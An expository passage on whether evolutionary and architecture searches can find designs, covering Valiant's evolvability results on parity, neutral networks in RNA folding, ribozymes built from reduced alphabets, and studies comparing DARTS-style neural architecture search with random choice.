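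| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The last column averages zero, so the program performs no better than random guessing. The programs x₁ and x₂x₃ also score zero, as does a constant. Every parity function except the target gets the same score, so the score doesn't show whether a search among them is getting closer.

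Other kinds of program do give the search a signal. The majority function, which returns whichever value occurs most often among the inputs, agrees with x₁x₂x₃ on two of the eight rows. Its performance is −½, so its negation scores +½. But majority also has a correlation of ½ with each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, so the result narrows down the target but does not identify it.

In general, the squares of a function's correlations with all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to at most 1. Majority reaches that total with four correlations of ±½. A query with tolerance τ can therefore detect at most 1/τ² parity functions, since the correlations with the others are small enough for the answer to be zero. The number of candidates grows from eight with three inputs to about 10¹⁵ with 50. A query with a tolerance of 0.01 can rule out at most 10,000 of them, so checking all the candidates for 50 inputs takes more than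 100 billion queries.

A learner who sees individual examples doesn't have this difficulty. If the inputs are written as zeros and ones, the row 100 has the answer 1 if the hidden parity function includes the first input, and 0 if it doesn't. The rows 010 and 001 show the same for the second and third inputs. Random rows work almost as well, because each one gives a linear equation, and a computer can solve a system of such equations quickly. Averaging the examples into a single score removes almost all of the information that identifies the target.

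### Applying the theorems to AI design

An architecture search that sees only each network's accuracy gets feedback similar to what Valiant's evolving population receives. But the training inside its evaluator adjusts weights using feedback from individual examples, which Valiant's model excludes. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that research on evolving neural networks often uses such feedback too. The theorem on parity therefore does not imply that a network found by evolution cannot compute parity. Grazzi and colleagues trained recurrent networks that learned parity from examples once the networks' multipliers could be negative.

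The theorems are also worst-case results, since a class counts as evolvable only if the process succeeds for every target in it. A person designing an AI system usually has a few targets in mind, and those may be unusually easy or hard. The theorems also describe how the time needed grows with n, so they don't settle what happens when n is small.

Another assumption is that the target stays fixed, while developers often revise their tests and goals. Kanade and colleagues showed that every evolvable class remains evolvable when the target drifts slowly, as long as the change per generation is below some inverse polynomial rate. For functions that compare a weighted sum of n numbers with a threshold, they give an algorithm that tolerates a drift of the order of ε/n, where ε is the allowed error, when the inputs have no preferred direction. With an ε of 0.01 and n of 100, the new target may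 differ from the old one on roughly one case in 10,000 at each generation. The result does not cover a sudden switch to a different task.

Valiant's basic model has no recombination, although most genetic programming uses it. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) reports a theorem by Varun Kanade that adds it to the model. If a learner that asks many correlational queries at once can learn a class in T rounds, evolution with recombination can succeed on the order of T log²(n/ε) generations. This can be much faster than mutation alone, but the theorem covers only classes that such queries can already learn, which excludes parity.

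Changing how the evaluator computes the score can have a greater effect. According to *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), if programs may output any real number and the evaluator uses squared error, evolvability becomes equivalent to learning from statistical queries in general. This makes some classes evolvable that were not under the original measure. Parity still cannot evolve, because it cannot be learned from statistical queries.

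The assumption that a search learns about its target only through performance is the one that fits modern design systems least well. A proposer that knows something about good designs may not need a gradient. If it suggests the right design with probability p on each try, it needs 1/p tries on average, however little the scores of wrong designs reveal. For the parity of 50 inputs, p is about one in 560 trillion for long random XOR programs with an even number of inputs, but a programmer told that the target is the parity of all 50 inputs can write the solution on the first try.

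This does not contradict Valiant's result, which concerns the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. Even if the target is known to be a parity function, there are 2⁵⁰ subsets to choose from, and the score gives no indication of which is right. Prior knowledge therefore helps most with designs that resemble familiar ones. It may also help by providing a starting point near the solution. In Odrzywołek's EML experiments, the search found deep formulas only when it started near them.

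Prior knowledge also weakens the effect of restricting primitives. Without XOR, a blind search must discover by chance how to build it from the other operations, and parity is rare in Langdon and Poli's samples of such programs. A proposer that already knows the construction can write it out immediately. If the proposer can also read the individual test cases, Valiant's model no longer applies, and the proposer can find a hidden parity function by solving the equations those cases provide.

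## Neutral networks and smaller alphabets

An evolutionary search often gets stuck because no small change raises the score. If some changes leave the score the same, the search can accept them and keep moving until an improvement comes within reach. A *neutral network* (unrelated to artificial neural networks) is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations. Removing building blocks can break such a network into pieces. Every design may still be expressible, but a search that relies on neutral changes can no longer move between the pieces.

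*Chance and Necessity in Evolution* (Schuster and Fontana, 1998) explains the idea with a game on two boards. The player moves a stone on the first board, and hidden machinery determines how a second stone moves on the other. The payoff depends on the second stone's position. Many moves on the first board leave the second stone where it is, and a player with no improving move can make these neutral moves until an improving one becomes available.

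### How RNA folds

Much of the evidence on neutral networks comes from RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit, written A, U, G and C. The chain folds back on itself where A can pair with U, G with C or, more weakly, G with U. The sequence of units is the genotype, and the list of pairs, called the secondary structure, serves as the phenotype. A computer can calculate a sequence's most stable secondary structure from measured energies.

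For example, GGGGAAAACCCC folds into a hairpin. The Gs pair with the Cs to form a stem, and the As make a loop at the end. Changing the second A to a U leaves the stem intact, so this mutation is neutral. Changing the second G to an A breaks a pair, because A does not pair with C.

With four letters, a pair can sometimes change one letter at a time without breaking. For example, G–C can become G–U and then A–U, staying paired throughout. With only G and C, any single change turns G–C into G–G or C–C, neither of which can pair. Getting from G–C to C–G without breaking the pair therefore requires two mutations at once.

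### Drifting through the space of sequences

In *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1994) studied how sequences that fold into the same structure are distributed among all possible sequences. They used inverse folding, which starts from a target structure and searches for sequences that fold into it. The basic method starts with a random sequence, changes unpaired letters or whole pairs, and keeps a change if it brings the folded structure closer to the target.

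There are far more sequences than structures. Chains of 100 letters have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. A formula by Schuster and Fontana gives at most about 7 × 10²³ structures for them, so an average structure has more than 10³⁶ sequences. Schuster and colleagues found that the sequences for a given structure are scattered more or less at random, and that a few structures are very common while most are rare.

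Schuster's *RNA Based Evolutionary Optimization* (1993), an earlier account of the same research, reports how much a sequence can change while still folding into the same structure. A computer started from random sequences of 100 letters and changed either one letter or both letters of a pair at each step. Every step had to preserve the structure and lead further from the starting sequence. About 20% of these paths ended at a sequence that differed from the first in all 100 positions.

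The same account estimates that every common structure has a sequence within about 20 mutations of any starting point. Schuster and Fontana later put the average at 15. A drifting population therefore keeps meeting new structures at the edge of its network, and it can find a common one without searching most of the sequence space.

This result does not extend to rare structures. Schuster and Fontana illustrate this with all 1.07 billion 30-letter sequences that contain only G and C. These fold into 218,820 structures, so an average structure has about 4,900 sequences. Only 10.4% of the structures have more sequences than average, but they account for 93.4% of all sequences.

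A 2006 review by Schuster describes drift in a simulated population that started as 1,000 copies of one random sequence and evolved towards the structure of a transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to make proteins. The average distance to the target structure fell in steps, separated by long plateaus. During a plateau the population spread out over many sequences and reached places from which improvements were possible, although the average distance showed no progress. When an improved molecule appeared, its descendants took over and the spread collapsed.

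### When a network breaks into pieces

Christian Reidys, Peter Stadler and Peter Schuster used the mathematics of random graphs to work out when a neutral network is connected. The relevant quantity is λ, the average share of single mutations that preserve the structure. For an alphabet of k letters, the threshold is

λ\* = 1 − k^(−1/(k−1)).

The model predicts a single connected network above the threshold, and one giant piece with many smaller ones below it. The threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for two letters, about 0.423 for three, and 1 − 4^(−1/3), or about 0.370, for four.

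A simplified version of the model shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that every sequence of n letters belongs to the network with probability λ, independently of all the others. Each sequence has (k − 1)n neighbours that differ from it in one letter. The chance that none of them belongs to the network is (1 − λ)^((k−1)n). Since there are kⁿ sequences in total, the expected number of isolated members is

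λ × (k(1 − λ)^(k−1))ⁿ.

The number of isolated members grows with n if the quantity in the outer brackets is greater than 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is less than 1. The quantity equals 1 exactly at the threshold.

For sequences of 30 letters and a λ of 0.4, the bracket for a two-letter alphabet is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the formula gives an expected number of about 95 isolated members. For a four-letter alphabet, the bracket is 4 × 0.6³ = 0.864, and the expected number is only 0.005. The same share of neutral mutations can therefore leave a two-letter network disconnected but connect a four-letter one, because each sequence has three times as many neighbours in the larger alphabet.

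In RNA, a smaller alphabet also lowers λ itself, because fewer mutations can preserve a pair. In his review, Schuster calculates the average chance that changing one letter of a pair leaves a permitted pair. It is 2/9 with all four letters, 1/4 with A, U and G or with U, G and C, and zero with only G and C or only A and U. The table compares the thresholds with measured values of λ for a cloverleaf structure of 76 letters, and gives the number of different structures that sequences of 16 letters can form.

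| Letters | Structures at length 16 | Measured λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, U, G, C | 260 | 0.31 | 0.370 |
| U, G, C | 246 | 0.25 | 0.423 |
| A, U, G | 72 | 0.20 | 0.423 |
| G, C | 214 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| A, U | 44 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

None of the alphabets reaches its threshold for this structure, but the four-letter alphabet comes close and the two-letter ones fall far short. About five of the 76 neighbours of a two-letter sequence of this length are neutral, compared with about 71 of the 228 neighbours of a four-letter sequence.

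The table also shows that an alphabet can form more structures yet make it harder for a population to drift. G and C alone form 214 of the 260 structures, almost three times as many as A, U and G, because G-C pairs are strong enough to hold short stems together and the pairs available without C are weak. But a much higher share of mutations are neutral with A, U and G.

### How real RNA differs from the model

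The random-graph model assumes that each sequence belongs to a network independently of the others. In real folding, membership is not independent, because similar sequences follow the same pairing rules. Grüner, Giegerich and colleagues (1996), in *Analysis of RNA sequence structure maps by exhaustive enumeration .2*, tested the model by folding every sequence of up to 30 letters made only from G and C or only from A and U. They attribute the differences between the model and the computed networks to the physical properties of RNA.

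Schuster's review describes one such difference. The model predicts one giant piece, but some real networks have two or four large pieces of equal size. Suppose a structure has unpaired positions at the end of a stem, where two more letters could pair. In a GC sequence, a G and a C at those positions would extend the stem and change the structure, while two Gs or two Cs would leave it unchanged. Suitable sequences therefore tend to have an excess of either G or C, and the network splits into a G-rich piece and a C-rich piece.

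Even a connected network may be slow to cross. *Sequence-structure relations of pseudoknot RNA* points out that two sequences that differ in fewer than four positions can be connected only by a much longer neutral path. *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes* compares RNA networks with random geometric graphs, which connect only nearby points and so have longer paths on average than ordinary random graphs.

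The neutral paths in Schuster's review are shorter with fewer letters. For sequences of 100 letters, they reached an average distance of more than 95 with four letters, but only about 45 with G and C. The GC paths were short even though a single step could change both letters of a pair, which avoids breaking the pair.

A stricter evaluator can similarly restrict neutral drift without removing any building blocks. When four-letter sequences also had to form the right structure together with one fixed RNA molecule, the average distance fell to 75. With two such molecules, it fell to 40.

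Simulated evolution was slower with two letters, but it still reached the transfer RNA structure. A population of 3,000 molecules took an average of 400 time units with four letters and 1,910 with only G and C. Runs varied widely, and the typical ranges overlapped, from about 150 to 1,070 units with four letters and about 450 to 7,090 with two. Larger populations partly made up for the smaller alphabet. With two letters, 10,000 molecules took 560 units on average, compared with 900 for 1,000 molecules with four letters.

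Schuster attributes the roughly fivefold delay to the difference in neutral networks. The simulations are consistent with this explanation but don't isolate it, because changing the alphabet also changes how strongly the letters pair and how many sequences fold into the target.

### Working molecules from fewer building blocks

Computer studies of folding can show that a structure remains available, but not that a molecule with that structure would do anything useful. Several laboratories have tested whether molecules that speed up chemical reactions still work after some of their building blocks are removed. These molecules include *ribozymes*, which are made of RNA, and enzymes, which are usually proteins.

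*A Ribozyme That Lacks Cytidine*, by Jeff Rogers and Gerald Joyce (1999), describes an RNA catalyst made without cytidine, the RNA building block represented by the letter C. The ribozyme joins two pieces of RNA about 100,000 times as fast as they join without a catalyst. Rogers and Joyce evolved it in the test tube by repeatedly selecting RNA molecules that performed this reaction and copying them with some variation.

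Two years later, Rogers and Joyce put cytidine back and continued the evolution. The original ribozyme had a rate of 0.016 per minute, and the new one reached 0.32, a twentyfold improvement. At these rates, half of the molecules would react in about 43 minutes without cytidine and in about two minutes with it. Seven of the new version's 12 mutations added a cytidine. The other five mutations and the extra rounds of selection may account for part of the gain, so the factor of 20 may overstate cytidine's contribution.

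In *Development of a Functionally Minimized Mutant of the R3C Ligase Ribozyme*, Kurihara, Uchida and colleagues (2014) shortened the four-letter descendant, known as R3C, from 73 units to about 50. So a search that began with a restricted alphabet supplied a starting point for designs that used all four letters.

In 2002, John Reader and Joyce reduced the alphabet to two letters in *A Ribozyme Composed of Only Two Different Nucleotides*. They used uracil and diaminopurine, a modified form of adenine that pairs more strongly with uracil. Test-tube evolution again produced a ribozyme that joins RNA. In its active fold, the fastest version joined RNA about 36,000 times as fast as the uncatalysed reaction. That is roughly a third of the speed-up reported for the three-letter ribozyme, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

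Proteins normally use 20 amino acids. *An Active Enzyme Constructed from a 9-Amino Acid Alphabet*, published in 2005 by Kai Walter, Katherina Vamvaca and Donald Hilvert, describes a simplified chorismate mutase built from only nine. Chorismate mutase catalyses a step in making two amino acids that cells need. Hilvert's laboratory looks for working variants by putting them into bacteria that lack their own chorismate mutase. Without a supply of those two amino acids, the bacteria can grow only if their variant is active enough. A variant can pass this test even if it is less active than the natural enzyme.

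These experiments show that the missing building blocks were not necessary for the reactions tested. They are weaker evidence about how easy such molecules are to find, because the researchers reported successes from searches that people designed around a known target reaction. Those successes do not show how many other sequences or reactions the smaller alphabet would have ruled out. The rates also suggest that a smaller alphabet can preserve an ability while reducing performance.

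### Common phenotypes arrive first

Neutral networks differ enormously in size, so random variation produces some phenotypes far more often than others. *Neutral network sizes of biological RNA molecules can be computed* estimates the sizes for natural RNA molecules of 30 to 50 letters. More than 10²² sequences share the predicted structure of one molecule from the microbe *Pyrococcus abyssi*. Fewer than one structure in 30,000 has a larger network. Even so, this molecule's network contains only about one in 100 million of all 50-letter sequences.

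In *The Arrival of the Frequent* (2014), Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis worked out how a phenotype's share of all genotypes affects when it first appears in an evolving population. The time until it appears is roughly proportional to 1/F, where F is that share. If a population produces 10,000 new mutants per generation, a phenotype with a share of one in 1,000 would appear about ten times per generation, while one with a share of one in a billion would take about 100,000 generations to appear.

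Selection can only favour a phenotype that has appeared. In simulations with both RNA and an artificial random map, Schaper and Louis found that a common phenotype could take over a population even when a rarer one would have been fitter. How common a phenotype is overall is only an approximate guide to how likely it is to appear. In RNA, the structures one mutation away from a given sequence are not a random sample of all structures, so a rare structure may be unusually close or unusually far away.

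The bias often favours simple outputs. Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Louis proposed a general upper limit in their 2018 paper *Input–Output Maps Are Strongly Biased Towards Simple Outputs*:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b).

P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x. K(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, usually based on how well x can be compressed, because no program can calculate the exact value in general. The constants a and b depend on the map from inputs to outputs but not on x. If a is 1, the upper limit on P(x) is about a million times lower for an output that needs 20 more bits to describe.

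They tested the limit on several kinds of map, including RNA folding, systems of differential equations and a model of plant growth. It applies to maps that can themselves be described briefly. Since it is only an upper limit, a simple output can also be rare. The samples of Boolean programs that Hu and colleagues studied show a similar tendency, with the constant "false" by far the most common function.

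Changing the primitives changes the map and can therefore change which outputs are common, as happened when Langdon and Poli added XOR to their primitives. Restricting the primitives may even steer the search towards an unwanted design if the remaining ones make that design easier to write.

A strong bias does not necessarily trap a search. Sam Greenbury, Louis and Sebastian Ahnert tested this in *The Structure of Genotype-Phenotype Maps Makes Fitness Landscapes Navigable* (2022). They used models of RNA folding, protein folding and protein complex assembly, and gave each phenotype a random fitness. They found that almost any phenotype could reach the fittest one without fitness ever falling, along a path that could include any number of neutral steps. In simulations with real functional RNA sequences, populations were also likely to follow these paths.

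A calculation with made-up numbers shows why large networks help. Suppose a phenotype is fitter than 90% of the others, and fitness is random. If only five different phenotypes are one mutation away, the chance that none of them is fitter is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If drifting along the network brings 100 different phenotypes within one mutation, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Breaking the network into small pieces would leave fewer phenotypes within reach of each piece and make dead ends more likely.

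Even when a path exists, a population may have to drift for a long time before it reaches the right edge of a network, and Schaper and Louis's calculation still applies to how often a rare phenotype appears. Greenbury and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that evolution usually gets trapped on low peaks, but it does not imply that every fit design is easy to find.

### The dispute over evolved circuits

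Researchers who evolve electronic circuits disagree about whether neutral drift helps in practice. Much of the debate concerns Cartesian genetic programming, where mutations can change disconnected gates without affecting the score. If a later mutation connects one of these gates, a block of new circuitry takes effect at once.

Julian Miller developed the method with Peter Thomson, and he and several colleagues argued that this freedom is valuable. In *The Advantages of Landscape Neutrality in Digital Circuit Evolution* (2000), Vesselin Vassilev and Miller studied circuits that multiply two three-bit numbers and concluded that neutral changes help evolution find them.

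In 2002, Tina Yu and Miller applied the argument to a harder case in *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Not Hard with Neutrality*. A needle-in-a-haystack problem gives every wrong answer the same score, so every change is neutral until the search finds a solution. One of their examples was parity with only XOR and its negation as gates. Across four problems, they reported that neutral drift improved the success rate in most cases and did no harm in the others.

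Mark Collins replied in 2005 with *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Harder with Neutrality*. He compared the search with random sampling of formulas made from the same gates, and random sampling did considerably better. For this form of parity with 12 inputs, about one in 4,096 long random formulas is correct if we count only formulas that contain an even number of inputs, including repeats. A program that generates such formulas at random would therefore need only about 4,000 attempts on average to find a solution.

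Collins traced the poor performance to the representation that makes neutral drift possible. Disconnected gates take up room in the genotype without adding to the formula, so random genotypes can produce formulas much shorter than their number of gates would allow. A formula with fewer than 12 inputs cannot compute the parity of 12 inputs. Drift kept the search moving, but through a sample that contained fewer solutions than a sample of ordinary random formulas would.

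The critique is strongest for problems like parity, where no neutral change can lead to a better partial solution. Partial solutions do earn credit when the target is an AND, and Dang and colleagues' time limit for that task was better when the search accepted equally good mutants. But spare gates also helped when the search accepted only improvements, which rules out neutral drift, so they can help for other reasons.

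## Architecture search with ready-made layers

Miller and Collins argued about circuits made of single gates, but neural architecture search (NAS) has mostly used much larger primitives, whole layers that people had already found useful. The best-studied search space of this kind comes from *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018). *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a year of papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost 80% of those that proposed a new NAS method reported at least some of their main results in the DARTS space or a closely related one, and about 60% reported results only there.

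### One cell, repeated

DARTS designs a small module called a cell and builds the final network by stacking copies of it. The approach follows NASNet, which White and colleagues call the first modern cell-based search space. NASNet contains about 10³⁵ architectures. A cell found on small images can be used for larger ones by stacking more copies, so the computationally intensive search needs to run only on the small images.

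A DARTS cell has seven nodes. Two input nodes receive the outputs of the previous two cells. Each of the four intermediate nodes takes two earlier nodes as inputs, applies one operation to each and adds the results. The output node joins the four intermediate results together. The search can choose from seven operations:

- separable convolutions, a cheaper form of convolution, with 3×3 or 5×5 filters
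- dilated separable convolutions, whose filters have gaps so that they cover a wider area, in the same two sizes
- 3×3 max pooling and 3×3 average pooling, which replace each value with the largest or the average value around it
- the identity, or skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged

The search designs two cells. The normal cell preserves the height and width of the image, and the reduction cell halves them. To count the possible cells, Liu and colleagues multiply the choices at each intermediate node. The first node has only one possible pair of inputs, and the next three have 3, 6 and 10. With seven choices for each of the eight operations, this gives

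1 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 7⁸ = 1,037,664,180,

or about 10⁹ cells. Choosing a normal cell and a reduction cell independently gives about 10¹⁸ architectures.

DARTS puts all the operations on every connection at once, instead of trying them one at a time, and gives each a mixing weight. Gradient descent adjusts the layers' own weights on half of the training images and the mixing weights on the other half. At the end, each node keeps its two strongest inputs. Four such runs took four GPU days (one GPU running for four days), compared with 2,000 for NASNet and 3,150 for AmoebaNet, an evolutionary search. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the DARTS network had an error of 2.76%, close to NASNet's 2.65% and AmoebaNet's 2.55%.

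Liu and colleagues fixed everything outside the cell by hand. For CIFAR-10, the final network always had 20 cells, with reduction cells one third and two thirds of the way through. All normal cells were identical, and each cell could read only from the two before it. Liu and colleagues also chose the number of channels, the order of steps inside each convolution and the training recipe. The list of operations for images contained no attention layer and nothing smaller than a layer, and each cell could have at most four intermediate nodes.

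### What the best designs had in common

Wan and colleagues studied more than 50,000 evaluated architectures from the DARTS space. Random sampling and more than ten different search methods had produced them, so any shared pattern was unlikely to come from a single method. They concentrated on the best 5%, or 2,589 architectures, and gave each operation in them an importance score:

importance = average accuracy of the neighbours − accuracy of the original.

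Wan and colleagues scored each operation in an architecture by comparing the architecture's accuracy with the average accuracy of its neighbours, which differ only in that operation. A neighbour either replaces the operation with another primitive or moves one end of its connection. If an architecture has an accuracy of 94.5% and its neighbours average 94.0%, the operation scores −0.5 points and matters. If the neighbours average 94.48%, the difference is smaller than the noise between training runs. The threshold was 0.1 points. Training every neighbour would have taken too much computation, so they used a model to predict accuracy, then trained some architectures from scratch to check the main results.

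Most of the 16 operations in each architecture, eight per cell, mattered little. When Wan and colleagues disabled operations one by one in 30 of the best architectures, starting with the least important, they could remove six on average before accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. Disabling almost half of the operations in this order did about as much damage as disabling the two most important. The reduction cell mattered much less than the normal cell. Replacing the reduction cell with a copy of the normal cell made no significant difference, but replacing the normal cell with a copy of the reduction cell did.

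The best normal cells overwhelmingly used three of the seven primitives: the two separable convolutions and the skip connection. The other four appeared occasionally and were almost never important. Skip connections helped when they carried one of the cell's inputs around a convolution. This arrangement, called a residual link, is familiar from the human-designed ResNet. Of the best architectures, 98.5% had such a link, while about half would be expected to have one in a random sample.

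Wan and colleagues then tested whether these patterns were enough by generating architectures at random under two rules. Skip connections had to link both inputs to the first intermediate node, and every other operation had to be a separable convolution. The rules leave 180 × 2⁶ = 11,520 cells of each type, which combine into about 130 million architectures, roughly one in eight billion of the original space.

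Two of these random architectures, trained at full size, had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. Nine architectures from published search methods, retrained the same way, had errors of 2.27% to 2.92%. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, the two random architectures had errors of 24.4% and 23.9%, compared with published results of 24.0% to 27.3%. Two full-size networks are a small sample, but 30 smaller ones also fell within a narrow, competitive range. Editing the nine published architectures to follow the rules improved six and made the other three only slightly worse.

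The rules came from studying what earlier searches had found, so the experiment does not show that good cells were obvious from the start. However, Wan and colleagues note that successful human-designed networks such as Xception already combined residual links with separable convolutions.

### How 10¹⁸ designs can behave alike

The figure of 10¹⁸ architectures comes from multiplying the options for every choice, including choices that make no difference to performance. Designing the reduction cell separately squares the number of architectures, from 10⁹ to 10¹⁸, but adds little variety in performance. If six of an architecture's 16 operations could each be any of the seven primitives without affecting accuracy, 7⁶ = 117,649 designs would perform alike, even counting only those with the same wiring. The number of architectures is therefore a poor guide to how many perform differently, as in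 the neutral networks of RNA, where many sequences fold into the same structure.

The primitives also overlap. In *Rethinking Neural Operations for Diverse Tasks*, Roberts, Khodak and colleagues (2021) found that every operation in a version of the DARTS list with ordinary convolutions, except max pooling, is a form of convolution. Average pooling is a convolution whose nine filter weights are all 1/9, and the identity is a convolution with a single weight of 1. A network without average pooling can therefore still learn to average if training sets the filter weights to 1/9. Including average pooling in the list means the search can fix this behaviour in advance.

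Changing the list of available layers can have little effect on accuracy. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) built a deliberately poor list with plain convolutions of up to 11×11, two sizes of max pooling, the skip connection and an option for no connection. They trained 56 random architectures from it and compared them with 214 from the original search space. The accuracy distributions differed by only 0.18 percentage points. They concluded that the fixed structure of the cell probably accounts for most of the performance.

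Networks with equal accuracy can still behave differently. Two networks that each classify 97% of 10,000 test images correctly may make their 300 mistakes on different images, and they might also respond differently to unusual inputs. Accuracy alone can't distinguish them, so these studies are stronger evidence that the networks score alike than that they compute similar things.

### Search against random choice

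The first signs of this redundancy came in 2019, when several groups compared leading search methods with random choice. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) scored thousands of random architectures and fully trained the most promising. To make scoring faster, they used weight sharing, in which all candidates use one common set of weights instead of training separately. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) used a weaker baseline, training one random architecture per run without any selection and averaging the results over ten runs.

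| Comparison | Measure | Search method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Talwalkar | CIFAR-10 error (lower is better) | DARTS: 2.76% | 2.85% |
| Li and Talwalkar | Penn Treebank perplexity, a measure of text prediction (lower is better) | DARTS: 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 accuracy (higher is better) | DARTS: 96.62% | 96.48% |
| Yu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 accuracy (higher is better) | NAO: 96.86% | 96.48% |

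The small differences on Penn Treebank are within the variation between runs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their random search with different seeds, its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5.

Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the architectures chosen by the search did worse on average than random ones from the same space. On CIFAR-10, 214 architectures sampled at random from the DARTS search space averaged 97.03% accuracy, ranging from 96.18% to 97.56%. Retraining an architecture with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, enough to reorder many of the candidates. The training recipe had a far larger effect, with accuracy differing by over three points between the simplest recipe and the most elaborate.

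A narrow search space was only part of the explanation. Yu and colleagues also tested searches on NAS-Bench-101, a table of 423,624 architectures with known accuracies, the highest being 95.06%. When the ENAS method used weight sharing to estimate accuracy, the best architecture it found in ten runs scored 92.54%. When it used the true accuracies instead, its best score rose to 94.04%, and its estimated chance of beating random search rose from 7% to 90%. The space contained better designs, but the unreliable estimates from weight sharing made them hard to find.

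### What staying inside the space proves

DARTS can only output a choice of wiring and of operations from its list, so no run could have returned an attention layer. Because the searches stayed inside their spaces by definition, these results are not empirical evidence that a restricted list confines a search. They do show that the searches found little novelty, even in a space with 10¹⁸ designs.

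The lack of variety comes from the composition rules as much as from the short list of primitives. A DARTS cell has room for only eight operations, and the same cell repeats throughout the network. A search that could join the same seven layers freely would have far more designs to choose from. This finding therefore does not extend to every short list of primitives, since some, such as NAND gates, can be combined into circuits that keep growing.

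The choice of task may also have hidden some of the variety. Geada, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets*, argue that researchers already know what works on CIFAR-10, so they may tune their search methods toward familiar solutions. The team built eight new datasets for competitions in which entrants had to submit their search program before seeing the final test data. One task is to identify which of ten languages a word comes from when the word is encoded as an image, and another is to add three handwritten digits. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* later reports testing a language-model system on several of these datasets, at a cost of about $16 for the language task.

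How useful a primitive appears can depend on the task. Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre (2023), in *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?*, analysed three tables of trained architectures and found that a subset of the operations was enough to come close to the best scores. In a table covering seven vision tasks, architectures with at least one convolution performed best on average on six. On the seventh, in which the network reconstructs its input, those with a skip connection did best.

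### Loosening the wiring

*Bonsai-Net* (Geada, Prangle and McGough, 2020) kept almost the same operations as DARTS but relaxed the rules for combining them. Every cell could be different and could read from any combination of earlier cells, and a connection could apply several operations at once. This allowed about 3 × 10²⁹ versions of each cell. The search started with every connection present and gradually pruned the network during training.

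In this larger space, with its looser wiring, random architectures averaged 95.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.48% in Yu and colleagues' sample from the DARTS space. Bonsai-Net reached 96.65%, so the search now had a clear advantage over random choice, but it barely improved on the 96.62% that DARTS had achieved in the narrower space. The search also repeatedly produced a familiar pattern, in which many connections added a skip connection to a separable convolution, much as ResNet does.

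Geada later took this further in *Neural architecture search across expanded and infinite spaces* (2022) with SpiderNet, which starts with a minimal network and grows it in a space without a size limit. It produced competitive networks that consistently needed less time and fewer weights than those from random search, an advantage that comparing accuracy alone would not show.

### Widening the operations

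Roberts and colleagues changed the primitives themselves. Their starting point was a standard identity for convolution, in which F is the matrix of the Fourier transform, w the filter and x the input:

Conv(w)(x) = F⁻¹ diag(Fw) F x.

The Fourier transform turns convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication, and the inverse transform turns the result back. Roberts and colleagues replaced the three Fourier matrices with adjustable ones:

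XD(w)(x) = Real(K diag(Lw) M x).

K, L and M come from a large family of matrices that a computer can apply quickly, and training adjusts them along with the filter. If K = F⁻¹ and L = M = F, the operation is an ordinary convolution, so a search can start from an existing network and gradually move away from it. These "XD-operations" include average pooling, skip connections, dilated convolutions and infinitely many unnamed operations.

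Roberts and colleagues showed when the wider choice matters by rearranging the rows and columns of the CIFAR-10 images, which separates pixels that used to be neighbours. A convolution is then much less useful, because its filter combines nearby pixels. The right operation would undo the rearrangement and then apply a convolution. XD-operations include this combination, but the DARTS list does not. The table gives the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet with three choices of operation.

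| Operations | Ordinary images | Rearranged images |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutions | 91.7% | 58.6% |
| DARTS-type list | 92.7% | 58.0% |
| XD-operations | 92.4% | 73.5% |

The narrow list did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but it lowered accuracy by 15 points on rearranged images. A more advanced search with conventional layers and millions more weights reached 66.3%, about halfway between the results for the DARTS-type list and XD-operations. More resources can thus partly make up for a missing primitive, as they did for attention.

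XD-operations also helped on tasks outside image recognition. In simulations of fluid flow, they reduced the relative error of a convolutional network from 0.325 to 0.172, slightly better than the 0.182 of an operation experts had designed for such problems. On a collection of folk tunes, they lowered the error in predicting the next note from 3.23 to 2.84, though a published model that combines recurrence with attention had reached 2.37. The extra freedom makes the networks slower, and on the physics problems they took roughly ten times as long to run as the expert design. The family of XD-operations still excludes attention and max pooling.

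Widening only the choice of convolutions can be enough to get good results across fields. *Efficient Architecture Search for Diverse Tasks* (2022) describes DASH, which searches over convolutions with many filter sizes and spacings. On ten tasks from different fields, DASH beat all the other architecture search methods on seven and designs by human experts on seven.

### Why narrow spaces remain in use

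A narrow space gives good results even when the search is poor. Someone who picks a DARTS architecture at random can expect about 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the standard training recipe, whereas Bonsai-Net's larger space requires a careful search. The results can also carry over to related tasks. Without a new search, the cell that DARTS found on CIFAR-10 had 26.7% error on ImageNet, close to NASNet's 26.0%.
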